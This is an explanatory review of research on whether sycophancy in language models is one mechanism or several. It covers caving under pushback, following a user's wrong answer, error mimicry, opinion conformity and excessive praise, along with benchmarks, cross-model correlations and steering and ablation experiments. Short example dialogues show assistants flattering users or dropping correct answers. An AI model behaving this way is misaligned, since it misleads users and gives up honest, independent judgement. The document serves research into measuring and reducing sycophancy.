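# Whether different forms of sycophancy share one mechanism

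## Which behaviours are called sycophancy, and what would it mean for them to share a mechanism?

In research on language models, sycophancy is the tendency to please a user at the cost of accuracy or fair judgement. The term covers overpraising a weak essay, withdrawing a correct answer because the user doubted it, repeating a mistake from the user's question, and siding with whatever political view the user has just expressed. Researchers have not settled whether these are one problem or several. If a single process inside the model produces them all, measuring one form tells researchers something about the others, and a fix for one should also reduce the rest. If each form has its own process, a model could stop agreeing with false claims but still flatter people.

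Dictionaries define sycophancy as insincere flattery of the powerful, usually for gain, a definition that fits a chatbot poorly. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, use the word for a model seeking human approval in unwanted ways. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions: the user gives a cue that invites alignment, the response moves towards the cue, and the move compromises independent judgement or needed correction. A reply can meet all three without containing a factual error. Both definitions identify sycophancy by how a reply relates to what the user wants, so they don't specify the process inside the model that produces it.

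### The forms

Sharma and colleagues built four tests and ran them on five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all of which showed some sycophancy.

Biased feedback means judging work more kindly or harshly because of how the user says they feel about it. For example, a user might paste in an argument for banning cars from a town centre, say they really like it, and be told it is persuasive, while another user who says they dislike the same text is told it is thin. To test for this, Sharma and colleagues first asked for comments without hinting at a preference. They then added a sentence saying that the user liked, disliked, had written or had not written the text, and had GPT-4 judge whether the new feedback was more positive than the original. The score is the difference in these judgements between favourable and unfavourable hints. A single reply isn't enough to identify this form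 of sycophancy, since either verdict on the argument might be fair.

Caving is dropping a correct answer after the user objects. For example, a user asks for the chemical symbol for potassium, and the assistant answers K. The user says this looks wrong and asks if the assistant is sure, and the assistant apologises and says P. The user's objection doesn't propose another answer. The test for caving used one fixed challenge of this kind on five sets of questions, followed by a request for a final answer. Apologies were counted separately from changed answers, because a model can apologise for a correct answer without changing it.

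A user asks when the Berlin Wall fell and adds that they think it was 1991 but aren't sure. The assistant replies 1991, although it answers 1989 when the question comes without the hint. Some papers call this behaviour, following a user's stated wrong answer, sycophantic agreement or answer sycophancy. The original test also covers other hints. Its score averages the change in accuracy over hints that name a wrong answer, hints that name the right one, and hints that only express doubt about the right one. Experiments on model internals usually keep only the wrong-answer hint. They also tend to discard questions that the model gets wrong under a neutral prompt, because its ignorance would otherwise be mistaken for sycophancy.

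Error mimicry is repeating a mistake from the user's message without correcting it. For example, a user asks how Dickens uses the moors in *Wuthering Heights*, and the assistant answers without mentioning that Emily Brontë wrote the novel. Mimicry differs from following a stated wrong answer because the user is asking about something other than the mistaken fact. Sharma and colleagues took 15 famous poems whose authors every assistant could name, credited them to other poets in 300 prompts, and counted the analyses that repeated the wrong name and never mentioned the right one.

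Another form, opinion conformity, is endorsing the user's view on a matter that has no verifiable answer. For example, an assistant might agree with one user that remote work should be the norm, then agree with the next user that it shouldn't. Ethan Perez and colleagues studied this in 2022 with tests that language models had written. They found that larger models repeated the user's preferred answer more often, according to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) studies a narrower version, in which the assistant first stays neutral or disagrees, the user objects flatly, and the assistant then adopts the user's opinion as its own. This mixes opinion conformity with caving, so the results may not hold for a model that agrees straight away.

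Excessive praise consists of compliments to the user or their work that the work does not warrant, whatever else the answer says. A user who mentions teaching university statistics asks for a check on the mean of 4, 6 and 8. The assistant confirms that it is 6 and calls the reasoning outstanding. The same words might suit a seven-year-old. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, therefore compare the praise in a response with an estimate of what the occasion warrants, which rises with the quality of the contribution and falls with the ability one would expect of that user. In simplified form:

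excess praise = max(0, praise given − praise warranted)

A model can praise lavishly while disagreeing, or agree without praising. Excessive praise and biased feedback often occur together, but an assistant that praises every poem excessively, whether the user likes it or not, isn't giving biased feedback, because its response doesn't depend on the user's opinion.

Experiments also need to compare sycophancy with genuine agreement, which means agreeing with a user who is right. An intervention that stopped a model from agreeing with anyone would reduce sycophancy but be useless. Some researchers use the term for behaviours well beyond these six forms, such as emotional validation, but there is much less research on the model internals behind those.

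### Four meanings of "one mechanism"

The forms of sycophancy might share a cause in training. Developers train most assistants partly on preference data, which consists of pairs of responses labelled with the one that people, or a model standing in for them, preferred. They commonly use these pairs to train a preference model that scores responses, then adjust the assistant to earn high scores. If the people comparing responses tend to prefer replies that match their own views, that tendency could contribute to every form of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues think it likely explains part of the behaviour.

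Forms of sycophancy that have a common cause may or may not share an internal mechanism. A restaurant that pays its waiters mostly in tips may end up with waiters who compliment customers' taste and also keep quiet when a customer mispronounces the wine. The pay explains both habits, but a waiter could lose one and keep the other. A single mechanism can also have several causes, since the text from which a model first learns language and the preference training that follows might each strengthen the same internal process.

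The forms of sycophancy might instead share a direction. A model turns text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and a direction is a vector in the same space that is meant to track a behaviour. Two forms share a mechanism in this sense if the same direction tracks both, and shifting the model's vectors along it changes both.

Two forms of sycophancy might instead share components, meaning that the same attention heads, connected in the same way, produce both. Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information from earlier words to later ones. A small model has a couple of hundred, and a large one has several thousand. A set of components together with the connections between them is called a circuit.

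Finally, "one mechanism" can refer to a disposition in behaviour alone. Psychologists speak of a trait when people who score high on one item tend to score high on related ones. Models can be tested the same way, for example by checking whether those that overpraise also give in to pushback more readily. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) starts from behaviour, with nine preliminary facets drawn from dictionaries and earlier research, including agreement, hedging and obsequiousness. Strong correlations between forms would justify a single sycophancy score even if their internal cause were unknown.

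Two behaviours can share a mechanism in one of these senses but not in another. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, compared agreement with false factual claims and agreement on contested opinions. In five models, the top-ranked heads for the two overlapped far more than chance would predict, yet their directions were nearly orthogonal. Pandey calls sharing heads and sharing a direction logically independent. The reverse could also happen, if two separate groups of heads wrote the same vector. Behaviours can also share a disposition without sharing much circuitry. Caving to a content-free objection and following a stated wrong answer both end with the model abandoning a correct answer, and a model prone to one may well be prone to the other. But Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, found that content-free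 objections and stated answers engage largely different heads.

### Reading and changing activations

The evidence on directions and heads comes from a few operations on a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token has a vector, the residual stream, that every layer reads and adds to. Within a layer, the attention heads add information from earlier tokens, and then a small network adds the result of further computation at that token. Because later layers can read what earlier layers added, the residual stream is a natural place to look for a behaviour and to interfere with it.

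To find a direction, researchers record the residual stream h, at a chosen layer and token, for examples with the behaviour and examples without it, and subtract the averages:

w = mean(h, behaviour present) − mean(h, behaviour absent)

Whatever the two sets have in common cancels out, but any other difference between them stays in w along with the behaviour. For example, if the sycophantic replies are longer, w will partly track length, so Baez and colleagues trimmed their data until average lengths matched.

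The product h·w gives each example a score. AUROC is the probability that a random example with the behaviour scores higher than a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. A probe is a simple classifier that also scores examples, but it learns its weights from labelled activations. Researchers can train a probe on one form of sycophancy and test it on another. If the AUROC stays high, the weights learned from the first form also detect the second.

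Two forms of sycophancy can look alike in a model's activations without sharing a mechanism. A probe can detect information that the model never uses, or something trivial such as the wording of the reply. Baez and colleagues took activations after the model had finished its reply, and in one of their datasets a classifier given only the words of the reply reached an AUROC of 0.97, against 0.98 for the probe.

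For comparing two directions a and b, the usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In Pandey's comparison of factual and opinion agreement, its absolute value stayed below 0.14.

Steering goes further and changes the computation. While the model runs, the experimenter adds a multiple of the direction to the residual stream:

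h′ = h + αw

A positive α should strengthen the behaviour and a negative one weaken it. If the output changes as predicted, the direction has some causal effect on the behaviour. Large values of α ruin the text, so Baez and colleagues used only strengths at which at least 90% of replies counted as either sycophantic or non-sycophantic.

Projection ablation takes a direction out. With u as w rescaled to length 1, the operation is:

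h′ = h − (h·u)u

For example, if h had two numbers instead of several thousand, with h = (2, 1) and w = (1, 0), steering with α = 3 would give (5, 1) and ablation would give (0, 1). Both leave the second number unchanged because w is zero there. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) remove several directions at once, one from each of their datasets, in case a single vector misses part of the behaviour. Researchers also ablate components, such as a head, by setting their output to zero or to its average value.

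Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. Chen and colleagues run the model on a plain question, which it answers correctly, and again on the same question with a wrong answer stated by the user, which it follows. They then repeat the second run with one activation replaced by its counterpart from the first, and see whether the correct answer returns. Their measure uses logits, the raw scores a model assigns to possible next tokens. Let Δ be the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the user's wrong one. Then:

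recovery = (Δ patched − Δ with hint) / (Δ plain − Δ with hint)

If Δ is 4 in the plain run, −2 with the hint and 1 after patching, recovery is 3/6, or one half. A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the plain run's preference. Repeating this for each layer and attention head can show where the user's hint takes effect.

### Double dissociation

If adding a praise direction makes a model flatter more but leaves its factual answers unchanged, that is only weak evidence that praise and agreement have separate mechanisms. A single internal quantity could produce the same result if it led to compliments above 1 and agreement with false claims above 3. Raising it from 0 to 2 would then produce compliments but no false agreement. Neuropsychologists met the same problem in patients with brain injuries, because damage that removes a demanding ability and spares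 an easy one may have affected a single system that both depend on.

A double dissociation is a pair of opposite findings that together give evidence that each of two abilities or behaviours can change without the other. For example, Paul Broca's patients in the nineteenth century could understand speech but barely produce it, while Carl Wernicke's spoke fluently but understood little. Baez and colleagues apply this standard to sycophancy and ask for interventions that change each form while leaving the other intact.

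In the example with two thresholds, no intervention could produce false agreement without compliments, since any value above 3 is also above 1. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives the general proof, which assumes that neither behaviour decreases as the one quantity rises. If the first of two interventions yields more compliments and the second yields more false agreement, the quantity would have to be higher under the first and also higher under the second. That is impossible, so a single quantity of that kind cannot explain the results.

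Experiments on language models can violate the proof's assumptions, for example when a behaviour's rate is already close to 0% or 100%. In the main tests of *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, the unsteered model almost never agreed with a false claim and agreed with practically every true one. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore steered false agreement up and genuine agreement down, and each changed with little effect on the other. But a single quantity controlling agreement with the user could produce the same result, because increasing it could only raise false agreement and decreasing it could only lower genuine agreement. So evidence that the two are separate has to come from elsewhere, such as the angle between their directions. The comparison of praise with false agreement avoids this problem because both were steered upwards.

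The proof also assumes that the quantity changes both behaviours in the same direction. If it raised praise while lowering agreement, a single quantity could move them in opposite directions. Kadlec and van Rooij point to a stricter pattern, the reversed association, in which two behaviours move together across some conditions and in opposite directions across others. That pattern is enough to infer at least two processes.

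A neural network also involves more than one quantity. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (2022) present a network with a single route and a single mechanism that still shows apparent double dissociations, which they attribute to the tails of ordinary variation in performance. *Systemic neuropsychology* likewise holds that distributed systems can produce double dissociations without separable modules. In language models, anyone who tries every layer and steering strength and reports only the best result will find some selective effects by luck. Vennemeyer and colleagues partly guard against this in their steering study by reporting the share of layers at which the target behaviour moves by at least 3 percentage points and at least three times as much as any other behaviour they track. A double dissociation that passes such checks is good evidence that two forms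 of sycophancy can change separately, but it doesn't show that they have no parts in common.

With those cautions, the two accounts make different predictions for any two forms, A and B.

| Experiment | One mechanism for both | A mechanism for each |
|---|---|---|
| Steer along A's direction | B shifts in the same sense as A | A shifts and B stays put; steering along B's direction does the reverse |
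| Remove A's direction | B weakens too | B survives |
| Silence the heads that matter most for A | B changes too | B stays put |
| Test A's probe on examples of B | AUROC stays high | AUROC falls towards 0.5 |

Many results will fall between the columns, as expected if two forms share some heads or their directions partly overlap. Null results need care. In models with 70 billion parameters, Pandey found that silencing the shared heads no longer had a clear effect, although patching them did. This would be expected if other components can compensate for the silenced heads. An unchanged behaviour is evidence for separate mechanisms only if the same kind of intervention can change that behaviour when aimed at it directly.

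## Do the forms rise and fall together in what models say?

If the forms of sycophancy reflect one disposition, an assistant that is unusually prone to one form should be unusually prone to the others. The first data on this came from the five assistants that Sharma and colleagues tested in 2023: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA 2. All five are long out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

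Claude 1.3 caved the most when challenged, changing 86% of its answers and admitting to a mistake on 98% of questions, against 32% and 42% for GPT-4. When the user suggested a wrong answer, though, LLaMA 2 lost the most accuracy, up to 27%. GPT-4 was the most robust on both tests. Sharma and colleagues describe biased feedback and error mimicry as frequent, but they don't name a worst assistant on either. Five assistants are too few to show much about whether the forms rise and fall together, and GPT-4's robustness may have little to do with sycophancy, since Sharma and colleagues note that the more capable models tended to lose less accuracy when challenged.

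### What researchers count as sycophancy

*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and sorts the behaviours in them along two dimensions. One is whether the model responds to the user's position, such as a claim or an opinion, or to the user as a person. The other is whether it does so explicitly or through framing, omission and tone. The table gives the number of papers in each cell, and one paper can count in several cells.

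| | Position: verifiable | Position: subjective | Person: traits | Person: emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 44 | 30 | 12 | 11 |
| Implicit | 11 | 16 | 1 | 5 |

Caving and following a stated wrong answer both belong to the cell with 44 papers, and error mimicry belongs to the one below it. Opinion conformity is explicit and subjective, while excessive praise concerns the user's traits. Biased feedback is harder to classify. Ye and colleagues group it with praise, as inflated evaluation of a user's writing, but the original test measures how much the model's verdict changes with the user's stated feelings. Evidence on correlations will be thin for implicit deference to a user's abilities, which only one paper in the review covers.

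Ye and colleagues then asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). About 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but they disagreed about what it is. A single expert's ratings had a reliability of 0.18, where 1 is perfect, although the average over all 106 had a reliability of 0.96. Switching from a correct to an incorrect position after pushback was rated most sycophantic, and unwarranted praise also scored high, at 1.74. The disputed behaviours were mostly implicit ones directed at the person: using deferential language, mirroring the user's style, giving simpler answers to people who seem less educated, and leaving out feedback that might hurt. These averaged 0.14, close to neutral, while explicit behaviours towards the person averaged 1.15. For behaviours directed at a position, explicit and implicit ones were rated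 almost the same.

Non-experts also seem to perceive several aspects of sycophancy. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, participants' ratings of chatbot conversations fitted three correlated factors better than one, though they also gave evidence of a single overall construct. Both results concern how people classify replies, and experts could disagree about the boundaries of sycophancy even if one process in the model produced all of it.

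### Two benchmarks with opposite rankings

Ye and colleagues' main example of the confusion is two benchmarks with opposite results for Google's Gemini. Gemini was the most sycophantic of three models on *SycEval* (Fanous and colleagues, 2025), but the least sycophantic of 11 on the benchmark in *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

*SycEval* tests whether a model changes its answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user disputes it. The objections range from a simple challenge to a fabricated citation, and some come before the model has answered. Gemini yielded in 62.5% of cases and ChatGPT, which yielded least often, in 56.7%.

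ELEPHANT tests models on prompts without factual answers, using requests for advice and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. A language model judges whether each reply validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing. For most of these measures, the score is the model's rate minus the rate in human replies, so zero means the model does it as often as people do. A fourth measure is how often the model tells each side of a conflict that they are in the right. On posts where the forum had condemned the poster, Gemini's validation score was −0.01 and GPT-4o's was 0.76.

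Ye and colleagues explain the reversal by saying that the benchmarks measure different behaviours. This is plausible, since a developer could train a model to keep to its position on facts without making it any less soothing about relationships. But Gemini is a weaker example than it looks, because Fanous and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and Cheng and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash. The *SycEval* ranking also rests on a gap of six percentage points in a total that consists mostly of moves to a correct answer (43.5% of cases across the three models, compared with 14.7% for moves to a wrong one). GPT-4o is a better example because it appears in both studies and ranks lowest in one and among the highest in the other.

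The benchmarks also have faults. According to *FIGS* (2026), a measure based on whether a model changes its answer gives the same label to a justified correction and to caving, and ELEPHANT counts appropriate warmth as sycophancy. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found that small details of a prompt can alter a comparison between models. When they moved an instruction about answer format from the user's objection to the original question, caving rose by 19 percentage points in one small Qwen model and fell by 8 in another, on the same questions.

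Rankings also go out of date quickly. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared ten newer models on personal and workplace conflicts, which are similar to ELEPHANT's subject matter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the highest.

### Correlations across models

A better approach is to run several sycophancy tests on the same models and correlate the scores. Syco-bench does this with four tests: siding with the user over a friend, shifting towards the user's position, favouring an idea because it is the user's, and playing along with delusions. It describes the relationships between the tests as "generally weak", but adds that some of them may not measure sycophancy very well, which would also weaken the correlations.

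In the scores that Cheng and colleagues published for 11 models, avoiding direct guidance and accepting the user's framing correlate at 0.93 on general advice questions. Validation correlates with either at only about 0.1, so it looks like a separate behaviour. With so few models, however, one unusual model can hide or create a correlation. Without Qwen, which validated users far less than the others did, the correlation between validation and avoiding direct guidance rises from 0.11 to 0.48. On the posts about wrongdoing, validation and accepting the user's framing correlate at 0.84 with Gemini included and at 0.23 without it.

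Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models*, tested 15 models on factual questions when either a single authoritative user asserted a wrong answer or three simulated agents agreed on it. Models that yielded more to the user also tended to yield more to the group, with a correlation of 0.56 (p = 0.03). With 15 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.06 to 0.83, so the true correlation could be weak or strong. Zhang and Chen interpret the result as support for a shared mechanism. But both tests measure whether a model will abandon a fact it knows for a false one that someone else has stated, so the correlation is weak evidence about sycophancy in praise or feedback.

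The association is stronger in the flip rates that *Sycophancy as Material Failure under Pushback Loading* (Schessl, 2026) reports from an existing benchmark with five rounds of pushback. Anthropic's models abandoned a position in a debate 16% of the time and gave in to a false premise 55% of the time. For Google's open Gemma models, the rates were 63% and 80%. The two rates correlate at about 0.9 across the paper's five groups of models, but five points are very few, and the two tests didn't cover the same set of models. Two automated judges also agreed much less on the false-premise test than on the debates.

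None of these studies correlates all six forms across one set of models. None measures praise, and the closest behaviour they include is emotional validation. Together, they suggest that closely related behaviours rise and fall together and more distant ones may not, but the samples are too small to estimate how weakly the distant ones are correlated.

### Changing the conditions

Another approach is to change something about the conversation and see which forms of sycophancy respond. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 American students use a chatbot for their everyday questions for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then generated new replies with and without this history and measured two forms of sycophancy. They call the first agreement sycophancy, meaning overly agreeable or flattering personal advice, and scored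 it by whether the reply pointed out any wrongdoing by the user. The second, perspective sycophancy, is explaining politics from the user's point of view, and the participants rated how much the replies did this.

Agreement usually increased with context. A memory profile (a summary of what the model has learned about a user) raised it by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini, though GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Even conversations that had nothing to do with the user raised it by 15% in Llama 4 Scout. Perspective sycophancy rose only when the model could work out the user's politics, and then by about 0.25 to 0.5 on a four-point scale.

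The two behaviours therefore respond to different conditions, but this doesn't require two mechanisms. A single tendency to please would produce the same difference, because a model can approve of anyone's conduct without knowing them but can't adopt a view it hasn't identified. The measurements also differed. A language model judged the advice, people judged the political explanations, and only two models took the political test.

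Comparing a model at different stages of training is a harsher test, because training changes the model itself. Yang, Zehr and colleagues measured three forms of sycophancy this way in three open models in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026). The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses at three stages: the base model, which has only learned to predict text; the model after supervised fine-tuning, which teaches it from example answers; and the final model, which has also had preference training. Caving here counts only changes from a correct answer to a wrong one, and social sycophancy is an average of ELEPHANT measures.

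| Model | Caving | Opinion conformity | Social sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 → 53.4 → 42.6 | 71.4 → 91.8 → 91.7 | 41.2 → 76.6 → 74.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 → 60.5 → 67.9 | 71.6 → 79.6 → 93.5 | 52.9 → 83.9 → 86.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 → 50.9 → 45.7 | 72.1 → 84.8 → 93.5 | 47.5 → 74.5 → 74.0 |

During supervised fine-tuning, caving fell in all three models while the other two forms rose. The base scores may be unreliable, though, because base models often ramble or invent new questions, and Yang and colleagues had to filter out such replies. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 checkpoints and found caving largely absent from base models, which is hard to reconcile with base-model caving rates of 59% to 78%.

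The later stages avoid that problem. Between fine-tuning and release, caving and opinion conformity both rose in OLMo 3, but in Tülu 3 caving fell by 5 points while opinion conformity rose by 9. This resembles Kadlec and van Rooij's reversed association, which would point to at least two processes. But this inference requires treating two different models as two conditions of the same system, and the changes in caving are modest, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

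### Why scores can't settle the question

Forms of sycophancy that share a mechanism can still correlate weakly if scores bunch at one end of a scale, because that leaves little variation to correlate. All three finished models in Yang and colleagues' study matched the user's opinion more than 90% of the time, so they could differ little on that test even if they differed widely on others. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of several generations of Gemini, scores bunch at the low end instead, with 94% of untruthfulness scores at the lowest possible value.

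Different thresholds have a similar effect. In the earlier example, the threshold was 1 for compliments and 3 for false agreement. Models with values between 1.5 and 2.5 would all flatter and none would agree with falsehoods, so their scores would show no correlation.

Unreliable tests weaken correlations too. A standard formula in psychometrics gives the size of the effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

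If two forms of sycophancy had a true correlation of 0.8 and the test for each had a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation would be only 0.4. Small benchmarks with automated judges could easily be that unreliable.

Strong correlations can also mislead, most obviously when models differ in how much they know. A model that is unsure of an answer has some reason to defer, and *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) reports that models give way more when they are uncertain. On one set of medical questions, Qwen 2.5 32B gave way 52.3% of the time overall and 48.9% when it was fully certain. Uncertainty explained little of its behavior there, but across models of very different ability it could raise or lower several scores together. Knowing more doesn't always make a model give way less, though. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) counted only questions that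 a model had first answered correctly, and found that models often gave way more in the languages they were better at.

Training can also link behaviours that have separate mechanisms. A developer who decides to reduce sycophancy may add examples of both honest feedback and holding firm on facts. Both sycophancy scores would then fall, and that developer's models would look consistently better than a rival's. Models from the same developer also often share training data, so 15 models provide fewer than 15 independent observations. Using the same judge for both scores may also produce a correlation. *The Granularity Gap* reports a correlation of 0.40 between sycophancy and untruthfulness, but a single judge assigned both scores in the same call, so the paper treats the link as unverified.

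The same behaviour can come from different processing. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) examined three proposed modes of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier that saw only the text of the replies identified the mode 57.8% of the time, while the model's activations separated all three perfectly from layer 14 onwards. The modes also relied on different attention heads. The activations may partly reflect differences between the situations rather than between ways of giving in, so perfect separation doesn't prove there are three mechanisms. To find out whether two forms can change independently, researchers have to intervene on one and measure the other.

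## Can praise be changed without changing agreement?

By 2024, researchers could make a model flatter people by changing its activations. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, split the activations of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet into a large set of features, each meant to track one concept. United Nations University's *Unveiling the Mind of Claude 3 Sonnet* reports that when the "sycophantic praise" feature was held at five times its normal level, the model gushed at a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses". Congratulating the user on the invention was flattery, but it also accepted a false claim, so the demonstration couldn't show whether praise had changed on its own.

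In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer and colleagues varied praise and agreement independently and found that they could steer each in three open models with little effect on the other. The evidence is fairly good for direct compliments to the user. It is weaker on whether there are two kinds of agreement, and it doesn't cover biased feedback.

### Crossing praise with agreement

In the paper's running example, a user asks for 18 − 12 and says what they believe the answer is. The belief may be right or wrong, and the model may repeat it or not, which gives four cases.

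| | User believes 5 | User believes 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers 5 | Following a stated wrong answer | Incorrect disagreement |
| Model answers 6 | Correct disagreement | Genuine agreement |

Praise can accompany any of the four. If the user believes 5 and the model calls them brilliant and answers 5, the reply counts as both praise and following a stated wrong answer. If it instead praises them and answers 6, the reply counts only as praise. To make sure this praise is excessive, the prompts introduce the user as a mathematics professor at the California Institute of Technology.

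A knowledge filter removes questions the model can't reliably answer. If the correct answer is 6, for example, the model must, when asked neutrally, give 6 at least 2.7 times the probability of the next most likely answer and produce 6 in at least 40 of 50 samples. The same procedure covers nine datasets, including ones on arithmetic, the countries that cities belong to, and the meanings of Spanish words.

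Vennemeyer and colleagues wrote the praise into the replies. They varied the adjectives and sentence structure, and added decoys so that the praise direction wouldn't just track certain words. For example, "perfectly adequate" counts as neutral and "terribly effective" counts as praise.

Because praise appears equally often in all four cases, it cancels out of the agreement directions. Suppose that praise adds a vector p to the activation, that repeating the user's wrong answer adds a, and that b is whatever all the replies share. If half the replies in each group contain praise, then:

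w = (b + a + p/2) − (b + p/2) = a

The design doesn't force praise and agreement to have different directions. If the model used one feature for both, a and p would still point the same way.

### The angles between the directions

In Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, the directions for following a stated wrong answer and for genuine agreement are almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine falls to about 0.07 by layer 25, and the directions partly realign from layer 30. The cosine between the praise direction and either agreement direction stays below 0.2 throughout. Four other models, with between 4 and 70 billion parameters, show the same pattern.

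Llama 3.3 70B seems to encode whether a reply repeats the user's answer in earlier layers than it encodes whether that answer is right. Directions from the early layers separated agreement from disagreement almost perfectly, but they misclassified 42% of the replies that agreed with a user's wrong answer as genuine agreement. Directions from the late layers misclassified about 7%.

Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the model represents the two kinds of agreement separately. But the same angles could arise from a single agreement signal and a separate signal for falsehood. Let A be a vector that the model adds when a reply repeats the user's answer, and F a vector that it adds when the reply is false, with A and F at right angles. If the four cases are equally common, the direction for following a stated wrong answer is proportional to A + F, and the direction for genuine agreement is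 proportional to A − F. Their cosine is then:

cos = (|A|² − |F|²) / (|A|² + |F|²)

The cosine is close to 1 while F is small and falls to 0 once the model has identified the reply as false and F is as long as A.

These two signals would also explain why steering can change one kind of agreement and not the other. Adding A + F pushes the model to repeat the user's answer and to say something false. If the user wrongly believes the answer is 5, both pushes favour 5. If the user correctly believes it is 6, the pushes oppose each other, so genuine agreement may not change. The angle is therefore weak evidence that there are two kinds of agreement.

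The evidence on praise is stronger, because praise can't be built from the same two signals, A and F. A vector at right angles to both A + F and A − F is also at right angles to A and to F. The measured angles are only approximately 90 degrees, but praise would still need to consist mostly of something other than A and F.

### Steering and removal

The table shows the results of steering three models, averaged over all layers. Vennemeyer and colleagues targeted one behaviour at a time: they increased praise, increased the following of wrong answers, or decreased genuine agreement. The last column gives the larger of the changes in the two untargeted behaviours. All changes are in percentage points.

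| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Following a wrong answer | 16.63 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.67 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.34 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-4B | Following a wrong answer | 10.40 | 1.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.13 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.86 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Following a wrong answer | 7.09 | 0.55 |
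| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.55 | 2.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.75 | 7.89 |

In the two Qwen models, steering praise barely affected agreement. In Llama, it changed one of the agreement behaviours by 7.89 points, more than either agreement direction changed its own target. This may only mean that the steering was very strong. If the effects scale in proportion, steering that changed Llama's praise by 9 points, as in Qwen3-30B, would change agreement by about 2 points.

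They also tested what happens when one behaviour's subspace, the set of directions for it from all the datasets, is removed from the activations. Removing the subspace for following wrong answers reduced detection of that behaviour to chance, while removing the praise subspace had no effect on it. This adds little to the angles, though. If Π is the projection that removes a subspace, then:

(Πh)·w = h·(Πw)

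Removing the subspace from the activations therefore has the same effect on the scores as removing it from w, the direction used to compute them. If w has length 1 and a cosine of 0.2 with a single removed direction, the remainder of w has length √(1 − 0.04), or about 0.98. Removing a subspace with several dimensions could shorten w somewhat more, but a direction nearly perpendicular to the subspace will usually keep most of its length and pass the test.

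A second version of the test is more informative because it changes what the model does. Vennemeyer and colleagues removed the subspaces of two of the behaviours and then steered the third. They could still change that behaviour selectively, so the steering doesn't depend on the small overlap between the directions.

### Harder questions and longer conversations

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Qwen3-30B agreed with users' misinformation 49.8% of the time before steering. In one example, the user thinks there is a secret military base under Denver Airport. False agreement had started near zero in the main tests, but here it had plenty of room to rise or fall.

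Adding or subtracting the praise vector changed the rate of agreement by only 0.2 points, while the selectivity score for praise implies that praise changed by about 14 points. This is the best evidence in the study that praise can be changed without changing agreement. The agreement vectors had smaller effects. Steering against the wrong-answer direction cut agreement with misinformation by 4.5 points, and steering towards it raised agreement by 2.9 points.

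The evidence for the reverse, that agreement can change without praise, is weaker in realistic conversations. SYCON-Bench tests whether a model gives in over five turns as the user presses a false assumption. The wrong-answer vector made Qwen3-30B give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 for the genuine-agreement vector. But the two vectors had similar effects on the number of times the model changed its position, raising it by 0.14 and 0.10 respectively.

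Praise changed by 0.00 under both vectors. Vennemeyer and colleagues take this as evidence that praise is independent, but they don't report how much praise there was before steering. If the conversations contained almost none, a small increase in the tendency to praise might not have produced any. They also didn't steer along a praise direction in these conversations, which would have shown whether the praise measure could change.

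### What the praise experiment leaves open

Vennemeyer and colleagues measured praise and agreement in separate replies. For praise, they made the model complete a sentence that began "you are", limited the completion to roughly one adjective, and had a classifier rate it as negative, neutral or positive. If steering towards wrong answers leaves this score unchanged, the model's adjectives are equally flattering when it has to describe the user, but it might still have become more likely to offer compliments unprompted.

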